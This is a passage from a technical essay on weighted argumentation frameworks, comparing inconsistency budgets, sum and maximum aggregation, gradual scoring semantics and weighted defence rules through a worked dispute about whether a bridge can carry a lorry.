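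If we disregard the missing signature, the recalibration is accepted. That removes both complaints about the gauges, so both tests are accepted and answer the two objections. The smallest budget that saves the claim is therefore 1. The published method gets 2 because it assigns each test a budget of 1 and adds them as separate arguments. The graph meets the conditions of the proposition, since it is acyclic and bipartite, and no argument attacks more than two others or is attacked by more than two.

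Better bookkeeping could repair this example, but no repair is likely to work for all of them. Dunne and colleagues do not consider the following construction, which turns the set cover problem into a smallest-budget problem. Set cover starts from a list of elements and a collection of m sets, and asks for the fewest sets that together contain every element. The corresponding graph has these attacks:

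- Each element i has an argument uᵢ, which attacks the claim x.
- Each set j has an argument yⱼ, which attacks uᵢ for every element i in the set.
- Each yⱼ has its own attacker zⱼ, whose attack has weight 1.
- All other attacks have weight m + 1.

Deleting zⱼ's attack gets yⱼ accepted, and yⱼ then defeats the objections for all the elements in set j. If every element belongs to at least one set, deleting all the light attacks saves x with a budget of m, so the solution with the smallest budget never deletes a heavy attack. It deletes light attacks whose sets cover all the elements, and cost(x) is the number of sets in the smallest cover. The graph is acyclic because attacks run only from z's to y's, from y's to u's, and from u's to x. It is also bipartite, with x and the y's on one side and the u's and z's on the other.

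For instance, suppose three replies answer objections 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4, respectively. The smallest sufficient budget is 2, which rescues the first and third replies. The tree formula adds 1 for each of the four objections and gives 4.

Set cover is NP-hard, so a fast method for all acyclic bipartite graphs would solve every problem in NP quickly. Proposition 16 is therefore false unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. Converting the graph so that each argument has at most two attackers does not avoid the problem, because it moves the sharing further back, where the method does not detect it. The MaRDI portal, a database of mathematical research, lists about fifty works related to the article by Dunne and colleagues, and none of their titles indicates a correction.

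The tree formula is still useful on these graphs because its answer is never too low. Making all the deletions it counts does save the claim, and its only possible error is counting some of them twice. A reasoner who relies on it may reject a claim that the budget could have saved, but will not accept one that the budget cannot save. This guarantee does not hold for graphs that are not bipartite. In the 3-SAT graph for the contradictory formula "p and not p", the heavy attacks have weight 2. The tree formula gives 1 as the smallest budget that saves φ, because it allows p to be true for one clause and false for the other. The correct answer is 2.

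### Integer programming and the ConArg tool

A problem can be hard in the worst case and still be manageable in ordinary cases. Dunne and colleagues therefore express the search as a mixed integer linear program, a standard form of optimisation problem for which general-purpose software exists. Each argument has a variable that records whether it is in or out. Each attack has one variable for whether the reasoner has disabled it and another for whether it is dead, meaning that it no longer has any effect. The program minimises the total weight of the disabled attacks under these conditions:

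- The target arguments are in, and so is every unattacked argument.
- An attack is dead if the attacker is out or the reasoner has disabled the attack. Otherwise it is live.
- An argument is in if all the attacks on it are dead, and out if any of them is live.

For the bridge, the program disables the attacks of O1 and O2 on C. R is in because nothing attacks it, so O3 is out and its attack fails without using any of the budget. This gives the correct total of 2. The program also handles the set cover graphs correctly because they have no cycles.

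On a graph with cycles, the program as printed can give the wrong answer. In the house dispute, for example, the cases for and against buying attack each other. If the target is the case for buying, the program can mark it as in and the case against as out without disabling any attack. All the conditions hold, because an attack from an argument marked out has no effect. The program therefore gives a budget of 0, but the smallest budget that works is 5. It would also give 0 for the case against buying, which needs a budget of 1. These errors occur because the program lets an argument establish itself by defeating its own attacker, which the grounded procedure does not allow.

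A cycle of three attacks can cause the opposite error. If p attacks q, q attacks r and r attacks p, the program cannot mark each argument in or out and still satisfy the conditions. It must disable one of the attacks and count its weight toward the budget, even if the cycle is unconnected to the target. One possible fix is to let the program leave some arguments undecided and number the rounds in which it accepts the others, so that each accepted argument relies only on replies accepted in earlier rounds.

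Dunne and colleagues give no running times for their program. *ConArg* describes a tool that instead uses constraint programming, in which a solver assigns values to variables one at a time and abandons a partial assignment as soon as it breaks a rule. To test credulous acceptance, the tool requires the chosen argument to be in the extension and stops at the first β-grounded extension it finds. To test sceptical acceptance, it has to check every β-grounded extension.

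In the tests in *ConArg*, raising β by one multiplied the number of β-grounded extensions by roughly ten. The tests used random networks of 16 to 64 arguments, in which most attacks link neighbours on a grid and a few link distant arguments, and each result is an average over ten networks. In the networks with 64 arguments, there were more than nine times as many extensions at β = 4 as at β = 3. A sceptical test therefore soon becomes impractical, whereas a credulous test may find a suitable extension early.

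*ConArg* gives these results as counts and reports running times only for unweighted problems. On a laptop, the tool found the grounded extension of a graph with 100 arguments and 450 attacks in 4.3 milliseconds. Listing all the admissible sets was much slower, and in another type of random network, with 40 arguments, at least one of the ten searches reached the three-minute limit. Running the grounded procedure once therefore takes very little time, and the time needed to find a minimal budget depends on how many deletions must be tried.

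Russo, Mazzotta and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Correction Sets for Argumentative Causal Discovery*, study a related problem in programs that use argumentation to work out which variables cause which. The constraints that guide such a program may conflict, so it must keep the best subset, but existing versions choose a subset by rules of thumb. Choosing which constraints to give up resembles choosing which attacks to disregard, although the constraints are not attacks on a particular claim.

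### The price of accepting anything at all

If the reasoner only wants to escape a deadlock and does not mind which argument is accepted, the smallest budget is easy to find. It is the lowest total weight of attacks on any one argument, because deleting those attacks gives the grounded procedure an unattacked argument to start from. In the house dispute, the attacks on the case for buying total 5 and those on the case against total 1, so a budget of 1 is enough.

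Dunne and colleagues prove that in a graph with n arguments, a budget of 1/n of the total attack weight is always enough to leave at least one argument unattacked. Every attack has exactly one target, so the weights of the attacks on each argument add up to the weight of the whole graph, and the lowest of these n sums cannot be greater than their average. The house dispute has two arguments and a total weight of 6, so the bound is 3, well above the 1 the reasoner needs.

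Their example shows that the bound cannot be lowered. A central argument attacks each of the n − 1 others with weight 1, and each of them attacks it back with weight 1/(n − 1). The attacks on each argument therefore have a total weight of 1, and the whole graph has weight n. With five arguments, the four attacks on the central argument have weight 1/4 each. Deleting all four, or deleting the single attack on one of the outer arguments, removes exactly a fifth of the total weight. Baumann and Ulbricht (2019), in *If Nothing Is Accepted*, look for the causes of similar deadlocks in Dung's model and for minimal repairs.

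The bound does not apply to a claim chosen in advance. Suppose the graph contains only u, x and an attack from u on x. The procedure accepts u with a budget of zero, but accepting x requires deleting the attack, which takes a budget equal to the total weight of the graph.

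## Many weak attacks: sum, maximum or a graded score

A reasoner who deletes several attacks has to turn their weights into one number and compare it with β. Dunne and colleagues add the weights up, so ten misspelt names use more of the budget than one cracked beam. Coste-Marquis and colleagues keep the rest of the definition but replace the sum with any aggregation function that meets three conditions:

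- Raising one of the weights never lowers the total.
- If all the weights are zero, the total is zero.
- The total of a single weight is that weight.

Like the sum, the maximum meets these conditions. Under the maximum, β limits each deleted attack separately, so the reasoner may delete any number of attacks that each weigh at most β. The maximum also works without real numbers. A judge who can only sort objections into minor, moderate and serious cannot add them up, but can still disregard everything below serious.

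The three conditions are slightly too weak because the minimum also meets them. With the minimum, a reasoner could delete O3's attack on C (weight 6) and O1's (weight 1) and count the pair as 1. A companion paper by Coste-Marquis, Konieczny and colleagues, *Selecting Extensions in Weighted Argumentation Frameworks*, adds the condition that including a zero must leave the total unchanged. This excludes the minimum, since the minimum of 6 and 0 is 0. Combined with the first condition, it also ensures that deleting one more attack never lowers the total.

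### The smallest budget that gives an answer

In the three-argument cycle used earlier, a attacks b with weight 3, b attacks c with weight 4, and c attacks a with weight 5. The table shows the results as the budget rises. Its last column gives the results under what Coste-Marquis and colleagues call non-trivial sceptical inference, the sceptical test that ignores the empty set.

| β | Non-empty β-grounded extensions, by sum | By maximum | In all of them |
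|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | {a, b} | {a, b} | a, b |
| 4 | {a, b}, {b, c} | the same | b |
| 5 | {a, b}, {b, c}, {a, c} | the same and {a, b, c} | none |

At β = 3, the reasoner can delete only a's attack on b. At β = 4, it can instead delete b's attack on c, which gives {b, c}. The two functions differ only at β = 5, where the maximum allows the reasoner to delete all three attacks, while the sum requires a budget of 12 to do so.

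The last column shows why Coste-Marquis and colleagues want the smallest β that yields a non-empty extension. They regard obtaining the extensions at this budget as the whole aim of the construction. Each increase beyond this budget adds alternatives, and the sceptical reasoner loses conclusions. Under the paper's own definition, a very large β adds the full set of arguments to the other extensions, although Coste-Marquis and colleagues warn that it leaves the full set as the only one.

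Suppose the weights in this example are votes from five people on whether each attack is sound, and the attacks get three, four and five votes. Each attack has majority support, so a method that keeps whatever the majority supports keeps the whole cycle and accepts no arguments. The least-budget rule drops the attack with three votes and accepts a and b.

This rule can't help with a debate that has no cycles. If we trace back from any argument to one of its attackers, then to an attacker of that, and so on, we never meet the same argument twice. Since the graph is finite, we must reach an argument that nothing attacks, which the grounded procedure accepts in its first round. The grounded extension is therefore never empty, so the smallest budget that gives a non-empty answer is 0, and the reasoner deletes nothing. In a debate tree, the last statement on each branch is always accepted, even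 if it is a trivial point, such as that the report misspells a name. A useful budget for a debate has to be the budget for a particular claim, such as cost(C) for the bridge.

Coste-Marquis and colleagues address the opposite difficulty in the companion paper, where Dung's model gives too many extensions and the weights help to choose among them. They consider several criteria:

- the extension that attacks its attackers most strongly
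- the extension that receives the weakest attacks
- the extension with the best balance between the two, measured for the whole set or for its least defended member
- the winner of pairwise contests, in which each extension's attacks on the other are compared and a voting rule combines the results

In the house example, the second criterion is enough to choose between the two preferred extensions. The case for buying receives an attack of weight 5 and the case against receives one of weight 1, so the reasoner picks the case against without needing a budget.

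In larger examples, the winner can depend on the method. The main example in the companion paper has seven arguments and five preferred extensions, four of which win under at least one of the methods. The attacks on {a, c} total 7 and the heaviest weighs 4, while those on {b, e, g} total 9 and the heaviest weighs 3. So {a, c} is the least attacked extension by sum and {b, e, g} by maximum. Comparing extensions can't save the bridge claim, because its graph has only one preferred extension.

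### Ten trivial objections and one serious one

The choice between sum and maximum hardly matters when there are only two trivial objections, but it matters a great deal if the opponent raises many more. Suppose the opponent finds ten harmless mistakes in the report, each an attack of weight 1, and R still answers O3. Compare this with a dispute in which there are no trivial objections but nobody has replaced the cracked beam.

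| Dispute | Smallest budget for C, by sum | By maximum |
|---|---|---|
| O1 and O2, with O3 answered | 2 | 1 |
| Ten trivial objections, with O3 answered | 10 | 1 |
| O3 alone and unanswered | 6 | 6 |

If the weights are summed, the sound bridge needs a larger budget than the cracked one. Any β large enough to accept C despite the ten spelling mistakes also accepts it despite the crack, so no single budget gets both cases right. Seven trivial objections are enough to cause this, and an opponent with fewer can reach seven by rewording some of them if the person drawing the graph doesn't notice the repetition. If only the largest weight counts, any budget of at least 1 but less than 6 gives the right answer in both disputes, however many spelling mistakes there are.

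The maximum fails when small objections add up. Suppose the joint that holds the bridge together has twelve bolts, and there are ten objections, each about a different loose bolt. One loose bolt matters about as little as one old photograph, so each attack gets weight 1. With ten of the twelve loose, the bridge can't carry the lorry. The maximum is still 1, so a judge with a budget of 1 accepts the claim. The sum is 10, which at least indicates a serious problem.

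But the sum was also 10 for the ten harmless mistakes. Any aggregation function receives ten ones in both cases, so it must return the same value and can't distinguish the loose bolts from the spelling mistakes. They differ in how the objections combine, which the graph doesn't record.

The opponent can fix this by adding an eleventh objection, that ten of the twelve bolts are loose, with a weight of, say, 8. The budget for C is then 8 by maximum, which is sensible, but 18 by sum, because the bolts count once singly and once together. Argumentation researchers use the term "accrual" for merging several reasons into one argument. *Parameterised Gradual Semantics Dealing with Varied Degrees of Compensation* (Doder, Amgoud and Vesic, 2023) distinguishes accrual from compensation, where several weak attackers have the same effect as a few strong ones but stay separate. Another way to record the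 combined force is a collective attack, which several arguments make jointly. *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025) uses a model with such attacks and puts numerical weights on the assumptions behind them.

If the judge uses the maximum, the opponent has to state the combined objection. That seems fair, since it takes one sentence and the other side can then reply to it. But whoever draws the graph may split one serious objection into harmless pieces. If the crack appears as six separate remarks about its length, depth, position and so on, each with weight 1, the maximum drops from 6 to 1.

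The maximum is also easier to compute in a dispute between two sides that never attack their own arguments. For a given β, the reasoner deletes every attack of weight β or less against the claim's side and keeps every attack against the other side. These deletions can't harm the claim, and under the maximum they stay within the budget however many there are, so the reasoner doesn't have to search for the right combination. Running the grounded procedure once for each different weight in the graph finds the smallest budget at which the claim is accepted. Under the sum, the same problem is NP-hard even when the graph has no cycles, as the set cover construction showed.

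The advantage disappears in graphs that are not two-sided. In the 3-SAT graph, a budget of 1 under the maximum rule allows any of the light attacks to be deleted, as does a budget of n under the sum rule, so finding the right ones to delete is just as hard.

### Lowering a score instead of deleting an attack

Under both kinds of budget, an attack either stays at full force or is removed. A graded semantics instead gives every argument a score between 0 and 1, and each attack lowers its target's score by an amount that depends on the attacker's own score. Amgoud, Ben-Naim and colleagues (2017), in *Acceptability Semantics for Weighted Argumentation Frameworks*, define two such rules that parallel the sum and the maximum. Their model puts weights on arguments rather than on attacks. Each argument a has a base weight w(a) between 0 and 1, which is its score if nothing attacks it.

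The weighted h-categoriser, which extends an earlier rule by Besnard and Hunter for unweighted graphs without cycles, divides the base weight by one plus the sum of the attackers' scores:

score(a) = w(a) / (1 + Σ score(b)), over all attackers b of a

The weighted max-based semantics counts only the strongest attacker:

score(a) = w(a) / (1 + max score(b)), over all attackers b of a

In a graph with cycles, an argument's score may depend on itself. Amgoud and colleagues therefore start from the base weights and recompute all the scores repeatedly. They prove that the scores always converge and that only one set of scores satisfies the equation. This method avoids the hard search for which attacks to delete. In their implementation, even large graphs took only a second or two.

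In the bridge example, let C have a base weight of 1, the trivial objections (O1 and O2) 0.1 each, O3 0.6 and R 0.7. Nothing attacks R, so it stays at 0.7, and its attack lowers O3 to 0.6 / 1.7, or about 0.35. The h-categoriser then gives C a score of 1 / (1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.35), or about 0.64. The max-based rule counts only the strongest attack, O3, and gives 1 / 1.35, or about 0.74.

| Dispute | Score of C, h-categoriser | Max-based |
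|---|---|---|
| O1 and O2, with O3 answered | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Ten trivial objections, with O3 answered | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| O3 alone and unanswered | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The pattern is the same as with the budgets. The h-categoriser ranks the sound bridge with ten spelling mistakes below the cracked bridge, and the max-based rule ranks them correctly. The h-categoriser goes wrong more easily than the summed budget. Two trivial objections lower C's score almost as much as the unanswered crack does, and a third lowers it further.

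This happens because an answered objection still counts. R reduces O3's score to 0.35 but not to zero, and O3 still lowers C's score more than O1 and O2 combined. Suppose an opponent raises ten serious objections with base weight 0.6, and each meets a reply with base weight 1. Each objection keeps a score of 0.3, so the h-categoriser gives C only 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25. C's defender has refuted every objection, yet C scores much lower than it would with a single serious objection left unanswered. Under Dung's procedure, C would be in with a budget of 0. Under the max-based rule, C scores about 0.77 and the other nine objections make no difference, but one refuted objection still lowers C's score by almost a quarter.

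Amgoud and colleagues set out three strategies for weighing the number of attackers against their strength. Under quality precedence, the argument with the strongest attacker always gets the lower score. In their example, a Fields medallist asserts something that three students deny, and most people would believe the medallist. Under cardinality precedence, the argument with more attackers always gets the lower score. This suits a popularity contest between YouTubers, where each objection to one is a viewer who follows a rival instead. Compensation lets several weak attackers balance a strong one. No rule can follow more than one of these strategies. The max-based rule follows quality precedence, and the h-categoriser follows compensation. The rule Amgoud and colleagues give for cardinality precedence would be the worst choice for the bridge, since it gives C about 0.24 in the running example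 and 0.38 with the crack unanswered.

The strategies can also disagree in an ordinary argument with few attackers. *Inferring Attack Relations for Gradual Semantics* (Oren and Yun, 2022) gives an example in which somebody argues that some tomatoes are rotten because they are over a week old. One reply is that they were in the fridge, and another is that a friend ate one and it tasted fine, though this friend is a poor judge of taste. The h-categoriser scores the rotten-tomato argument at 0.42, below the friend's report at 0.44. The max-based rule scores the rotten-tomato argument higher, at 0.53 to 0.44, because it counts only the stronger attack, which is the reply about the fridge.

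A judge who must name a winner has to compare the score with a threshold. *Weighted Abstract Dialectical Frameworks* (Brewka, Pührer and colleagues, 2018) discusses this kind of question. For the bridge, a threshold of 0.7 makes the max-based rule accept C with two or ten trivial objections and reject it with the unanswered crack. No threshold makes the h-categoriser accept C with ten trivial objections and reject it with the crack.

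A threshold is a budget in another form. Under the h-categoriser, a claim with base weight w reaches the threshold t exactly when its attackers' scores add up to no more than w/t − 1. For C and a threshold of 0.7, that limit is about 0.43. Under the max-based rule, the same limit applies to the strongest attacker alone. Somebody still has to choose the threshold, which is no easier than choosing β.

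The max-based rule also leaves little room for that choice. Amgoud and colleagues prove that under it an argument never loses more than half its base weight. Even if a test showed beyond doubt that the bridge collapses under the lorry, C would still score 0.5. They defend the principle that no attack can destroy an argument completely by citing debates on subjects such as capital punishment, where no formal rule allows one side to defeat the other conclusively. A claim about load is different because a test can refute it, and a judge using this rule can reject C only if the threshold is set above 0.5.

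### Between the sum and the maximum

Doder and colleagues connect the two rules with a single parameter, α. For α of 1 or more, the score is

score(a) = w(a) / (1 + (Σ score(b)^α)^(1/α)), over all attackers b of a

With α = 1, the formula is the h-categoriser. As α grows, the strongest attacker dominates and the formula approaches the max-based rule. For α below 1, the formula omits the outer root, and as α approaches 0 it counts the attackers.

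With α = 2, C scores 0.72 in the running example, 0.68 with ten trivial objections and 0.63 with the crack alone. The order is now right, and the trivial objections still have some effect. The crack's base weight is six times that of a trivial objection, so it takes 6^α trivial objections to lower the score as much as one unanswered crack: 6 when α = 1, 36 when α = 2 and 216 when α = 3. Doder and colleagues prove the converse, that deciding how many equally weak attackers should balance a smaller number of equally strong ones determines α. A judge may find it easier to decide that than to choose α directly.

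The same formula could be used with a budget. Coste-Marquis and colleagues list sums of powers among the possible aggregation functions, and taking the matching root keeps a single attack's total equal to its weight. With squares, ten trivial objections total √10, or about 3.2, and the crack totals 6. With a budget of 4, the judge would accept C despite up to sixteen trivial objections but reject it if the crack is unanswered. However, the ten loose bolts also total about 3.2, so the judge would still disregard them unless somebody stated the combined objection.

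### Scores with weighted attacks

Assigning base weights to arguments brings back the problem with S, the claim that the report correctly identifies the liable engineer. O1's base weight of 0.1 suits its attack on C but is far too low for its attack on S.

Amgoud, Doder and Lagasquie-Schiex (2026), in *Gradual Semantics for Weighted Higher-Order Argumentation Frameworks*, describe scores for graphs in which attacks as well as arguments have weights between 0 and 1. They first combine the attacker's score with the weight of its attack, for instance by multiplying them, and the result replaces the attacker's score in the formulas above. In the bridge dispute, every argument can then have base weight 1, with the weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7 on the four attacks instead. C's scores stay at 0.64 and 0.74, but O1 can now attack S with a weight of 0.9, which lowers S's score to about 0.53 without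 changing C's scores.

Weighted attacks also settle the house dispute. If both arguments have base weight 1 and the attacks have no weights, both score about 0.62. Dividing the original attack weights of 5 and 1 by 5 gives 1 and 0.2. With those weights, the case for buying scores 0.52 and the case against scores 0.90.

The 2026 paper also lets arguments attack attacks, so each attack gets its own score. The reply that spelling has nothing to do with load would then weaken O1's attack on C without weakening O1 itself. Multiplication can cause problems in these larger models, so some of the rules need a different way to combine the numbers. In the paper's experiments, the scores settled in fewer than 20 rounds, even on large graphs.

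## Requiring a defence as strong as the attack

With an inconsistency budget, a judge can use weights to disregard weak attacks on a claim. The judge can also use them to discount weak replies, which makes acceptance stricter. In the bridge dispute, cost(C) stays at 2 even if R, the reply about the new beam, is only a rumour that attacks O3 very weakly. Under a weighted defence, a reply counts only if it is strong enough compared with the attack it answers.

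### One reply against one attack

Martínez, García and Simari, in *Operations on admissible attack scenarios*, build on a framework for attacks of varied strength that they introduced in 2008. It has no numbers. Whoever draws the graph sorts the attacks into types and says which types are stronger than which, and may leave some pairs uncompared. Suppose u attacks x and y attacks u, so that y defends x. What kind of defender y is depends on how its attack on u compares with u's attack on x:

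| y's attack on u, compared with u's attack on x | Kind of defender |
|---|---|
| Stronger | Strong |
| Equally strong | Normal |
| Weaker | Weak |
| Unknown | Unqualified |

In the bridge dispute, R is a strong defender of C because R's attack on O3 weighs 7 and O3's attack on C weighs 6. If R's attack weighed 6, R would be a normal defender, and if it weighed 5, a weak one. A judge who couldn't tell whether a builder's word outweighs a survey would call R an unqualified defender.

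The judge decides which kinds of defender to allow, then builds a cautious set much as in Dung's procedure. The set starts with the unattacked arguments. The judge adds every argument that has an allowed defender in the set against each of its attackers, and repeats this until no more can be added. Allowing more kinds of defender never removes an argument from the result, and allowing all four gives Dung's grounded extension.

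In *Acceptability semantics accounting for strength of attacks in argumentation*, Cayrol, Devred and Lagasquie-Schiex count a reply unless the attack it answers is strictly stronger, so ties and unknown comparisons favour the defender. If the attacks have numerical weights, y's reply to u's attack on x counts when w(y,u) ≥ w(u,x). Kaci and Labreuche, in *Preference-Based Argumentation Framework with Varied-Preference Intensity*, derive such degrees of strength from preferences that differ in intensity.

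Cayrol and colleagues also want to pick the best-defended set among those that pass, but there isn't always a single best one. Suppose two replies attack each other, so the judge can accept only one. The first answers an objection to claim A strongly and an objection to claim F adequately, and the second does the reverse. Whichever reply the judge picks, one of the two claims has a worse defence than it could have had. Cayrol and colleagues rank the two sets as equivalent. In some other graphs, their rule for choosing among the largest acceptable sets selects nothing.

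### Pooling the replies

Comparing replies one at a time ignores strength in numbers. Suppose R is missing and the evidence for a new beam consists of an invoice, a photograph and a builder's recollection, each of which attacks O3 with weight 3. None of them matches O3's weight of 6, but together they make a good case. Coste-Marquis and colleagues raise this objection to the framework of Martínez and colleagues, and propose a collective defence instead. An argument x is acceptable with respect to a set S if

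⊕ w(y,u), over all y in S that attack u, ≥ w(u,x), for every attacker u of x

⊕ is an aggregation function such as the sum or the maximum. With the sum, the three pieces of evidence have a combined weight of 9, which is enough to defend C against O3. With the maximum, their combined weight is 3, which is not enough, and the rule is the same as comparing replies one at a time.

In their paper's example, argument a attacks argument b with weight 2, and b attacks argument c with weight 3. In Dung's model a defends c, so the grounded extension is {a, c}. Under the collective rule it is {a}, whichever aggregation function the judge uses, because the only reply to b has weight 2 and is weaker than b's attack.

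Although c is no longer accepted, b is still rejected, since nothing answers a's attack on it. *Extending Labelling Semantics to Weighted Argumentation Frameworks* (Bistarelli and Taticchi, 2020) gives each argument one of three labels. An argument is IN if all its attackers are OUT and the IN arguments defend it strongly enough. It is OUT if an IN argument attacks it, however weakly, and otherwise it is UNDEC (undecided). So a is IN, b is OUT and c is UNDEC. In Dung's model, an argument whose attackers are all OUT is always IN. Under the weighted rule, a judge can reject an objection (b) without accepting the claim it attacks (c). This is reasonable if the reply casts enough doubt on the objection to stop the judge from believing it, but not enough to let the judge rely on the claim.

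Coste-Marquis and colleagues show that every set that is admissible under their stricter defence rule is also admissible in Dung's model. Each of their preferred extensions is contained in one of Dung's. There is still exactly one grounded extension, and it is contained in Dung's grounded extension.

Pooling has the same drawback as the summed budget. A debater defending C could drop the evidence about the new beam and instead raise seven quibbles about the survey, each an attack of weight 1 on O3. They total 7, so under the sum they count as an adequate answer to a cracked beam. The maximum would reject the quibbles, but it would also reject the invoice, the photograph and the recollection.

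More basically, the rule compares weights on two different arrows, which makes sense only if both weights measure the same thing. They do in the earlier bypass example, where each weight is a penalty multiplied by a probability. At first the two replies easily outweigh the objection that the patient will die during the operation, so the case for surgery stands. After the probabilities change, the objection outweighs both replies together. The case for surgery still stands under Dung's procedure, because the objection has been answered, but it fails under the collective rule, which is surely the better result.

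The bridge weights are less comparable. The 6 on O3's attack measures how much a cracked beam matters to the load, whereas the 7 on R's attack measures how well the replacement deals with the crack. It is reasonable to demand better evidence against a more serious objection, since an error there does more harm. But if the survey turned out to describe a different bridge, that reply should defeat O3 whether O3 weighs 6 or 600. Under any of these rules, whoever assigns the weights has to give a conclusive refutation at least as much weight as any objection it might have to answer.

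### Pooling the attacks as well

Bistarelli and colleagues find the collective rule lopsided. It adds up all the replies to an attacker, but if that attacker has several targets in the accepted set, it compares the total with each attack separately. Their own weighted defence adds up both sides. A set S defends x if, for every attacker u of x,

Σ w(y,u), over all y in S ≥ Σ w(u,z), over all z in S and x itself

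Pairs without an attack between them count as zero. A 2016 paper on *ConArg* gives an example with the set {b, c, d, e} and two outside attackers, a and f. The attacker a targets one member of the set and f targets two.

| | Attacker a | Attacker f |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the set | 7 on b | 5 on d, 3 on e |
| Replies from the set | 2 and 6 | 5 and 2 |
| One reply at a time | Fails, since neither reply reaches 7 | Holds, since 5 matches 5 and exceeds 3 |
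| Collective defence, by sum | Holds, 8 against 7 | Holds, 7 against 5 and 7 against 3 |
| Weighted defence | Holds, 8 against 7 | Fails, 7 against 8 |

The set is well defended against both attackers only under the collective rule. Bistarelli and colleagues prove that this rule is the most lenient of the three, since any defence that satisfies either of the others also satisfies it. Neither of the other two implies the other, as the table shows. All three give the same admissible sets if the judge uses the maximum of the weights instead of their sum. Even with the sum, weighted and collective defence agree whenever each argument attacks at most one other, as in the bridge dispute.

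When one argument attacks several others, a defence may be strong enough to protect each of them alone but not all of them together. Bistarelli and Taticchi describe accepted arguments as "consuming" the attacks that defend them. Suppose, ignoring O1 and O2, that somebody adds the claim E, that the bridge can carry a bus, and that O3 attacks E with weight 4. R's attack of 7 on O3 is enough to defend C against an attack of 6, or E against an attack of 4, but not both against the combined 10. The judge can accept either {R, C} or {R, E}. A cautious judge, who keeps only the arguments in both sets, accepts only R, but would also have accepted C before E was added.

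This is hard to defend for factual disputes. If the beam is new, the crack threatens neither claim, and the reply is just as good the second time. Pooling attacks suits cases where a defence is limited, such as when a fixed number of supporters have to divide their votes. For a judge weighing evidence, the collective rule seems better, because it lets one good reply protect every claim the objection threatens.

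### Tolerating conflict and tolerating a shortfall

A strict comparison can reject a set over a tiny difference, so Bistarelli and colleagues relax it with two parameters. The attacks between members of the accepted set may weigh up to α in total, which is the internal tolerance described earlier. The other parameter, γ, is the largest permitted shortfall in the defence against any one outside attacker:

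Σ w(u,z) − Σ w(y,u) ≤ γ

The sums cover the same attacks as in weighted defence, and the set must attack u at least once. With γ = 0 the condition is weighted defence, and with α = 0 and an unlimited γ it gives Dung's admissible sets. In the example from *ConArg*, the set has two attacks of weight 1 between its members and its defence against f falls short by 1, so it is admissible at α = 2 and γ = 1.

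One tolerance can sometimes replace the other. In a second example, a set of two arguments faces an attack of weight 8 and counterattacks with weight 5, so it needs γ = 3 to cover the shortfall. Adding a third argument creates internal conflict of 2, but its attacks strengthen the defence enough to remove the shortfall. The judge can accept either a consistent set with a weak defence or a slightly inconsistent set with a strong one, and Bistarelli and colleagues leave that choice open.

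The smoking-ban debate with the troll's remark about turtles shows the difference between the two parameters more clearly. The serious objection to the ban, that smoking is a matter of free choice, has weight 8. Research showing that smoking is addictive counters this objection with weight 9, so the defence holds even at γ = 0. But no argument counters the troll's remark, so with α = 0 the admissible sets are the same for every γ, and none contains the ban. The ban can enter an admissible set only if α is raised.

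Bistarelli and colleagues also try the method on 240 Amazon reviews of a children's ballet tutu. They extracted 44 arguments and 58 attacks by hand and weighted each attack by how often the attacking argument appeared. They then looked for admissible sets that attack every argument they leave out. Dung's model gives 256 such sets, too many to be informative. Setting both parameters to zero gives none. If no internal conflict is allowed, the lowest γ that yields any sets is 22, which gives 16. Allowing an internal conflict of 1 lowers that γ to 7 and leaves two sets.

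The conflict they tolerate is a real example of a trivial objection. One reviewer complained about high shipping rates, and this appears in the graph as an attack on the argument that the tutu ships fast, which 25 reviewers made. Expensive delivery can still be fast, so the attack probably shouldn't be there. But nothing attacks the complaint, so at α = 0 no qualifying set can include the fast-shipping argument. Every qualifying set must instead contain either the argument that the tutu shipped slowly, which has three mentions, or the argument that it never arrived, which has one.

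Bistarelli and colleagues require the set to attack u, which prevents the parameter γ from handling such objections. They compare an attack of weight 9 that meets a reply of 8 with an attack of weight 1 that meets no reply. The shortfall is 1 in both cases, and they add the requirement so that γ = 1 excuses only the first attack. Without it, an unlimited γ would excuse every attack from outside the set, and the link with Dung's model would be lost.

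Dropping the requirement would make γ a tolerance for trivial objections, applied to each attacker separately, as under the maximum. At γ = 1, {R, C} would become admissible in the bridge dispute even with O1 and O2 unanswered, while C would still fail against an unanswered crack. But the set would have to exclude O1 and O2, although both are true and nothing attacks them. The deletion budget avoids this by removing the arrows, so the judge can keep all four arguments.

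### Flimsy rebuttals and flimsy objections

In the full bridge dispute, no weighted defence can get C accepted. R adequately answers O3 at weight 7 but not at weight 5, and C is OUT in both cases because O1 and O2 are IN and attack it. The replies to O1 and O2 have a total weight of zero, which is less than any positive weight. Coste-Marquis and colleagues also show that their grounded extension lies inside Dung's, which excludes C, so theirs must exclude it too.

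The next table compares the rules with and without the two petty objections. "Budget" means credulous acceptance at β = 2. The last column applies the same budget and then requires a collective defence in the remaining graph.

| Dispute | Dung | Collective defence | Budget | Budget and collective defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R at 7, no O1 or O2 | C in | C in | C in | C in |
| R at 5, no O1 or O2 | C in | C not in | C in | C not in |
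| R at 7, with O1 and O2 | C not in | C not in | C in | C in |
| R at 5, with O1 and O2 | C not in | C not in | C in | C not in |

If a reply of 5 is too weak to answer the crack, only the last column is right in every row. Collective defence prevents C from being accepted because of a weak rebuttal, and the budget prevents it from being rejected because of weak objections. A judge who adopts only one of them will still make the error that the other prevents. Martínez and colleagues also treat these as separate problems. Their paper covers the quality of defences and leaves for future work a version in which the judge declares some attacks tolerable and ignores them.

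The combined rule also makes the smallest budget for C depend on the strength of R. With O1 and O2 present, C needs a budget of 2 if R's attack weighs 6 or more. If R's attack weighs 5.9, the judge must also disregard O3's attack, and the budget rises to 8. A small γ would move this threshold but not make it less abrupt. An opponent could exploit the threshold without new evidence against R, by persuading the judge that the crack is slightly more serious than R can answer.

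Even under a strict defence rule, a weak rebuttal can defeat the objection it attacks. Let R be the rumour again, attacking O3, the survey's finding of a cracked beam, with weight 0.1, and remove O1 and O2. The rumour can't defend C, so C is UNDEC. But nothing attacks the rumour, so it is IN and O3 is OUT. To accept that the beam is cracked, the judge has to disregard the rumour's attack, which requires a budget of 0.1.

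## Where the weights come from in practice

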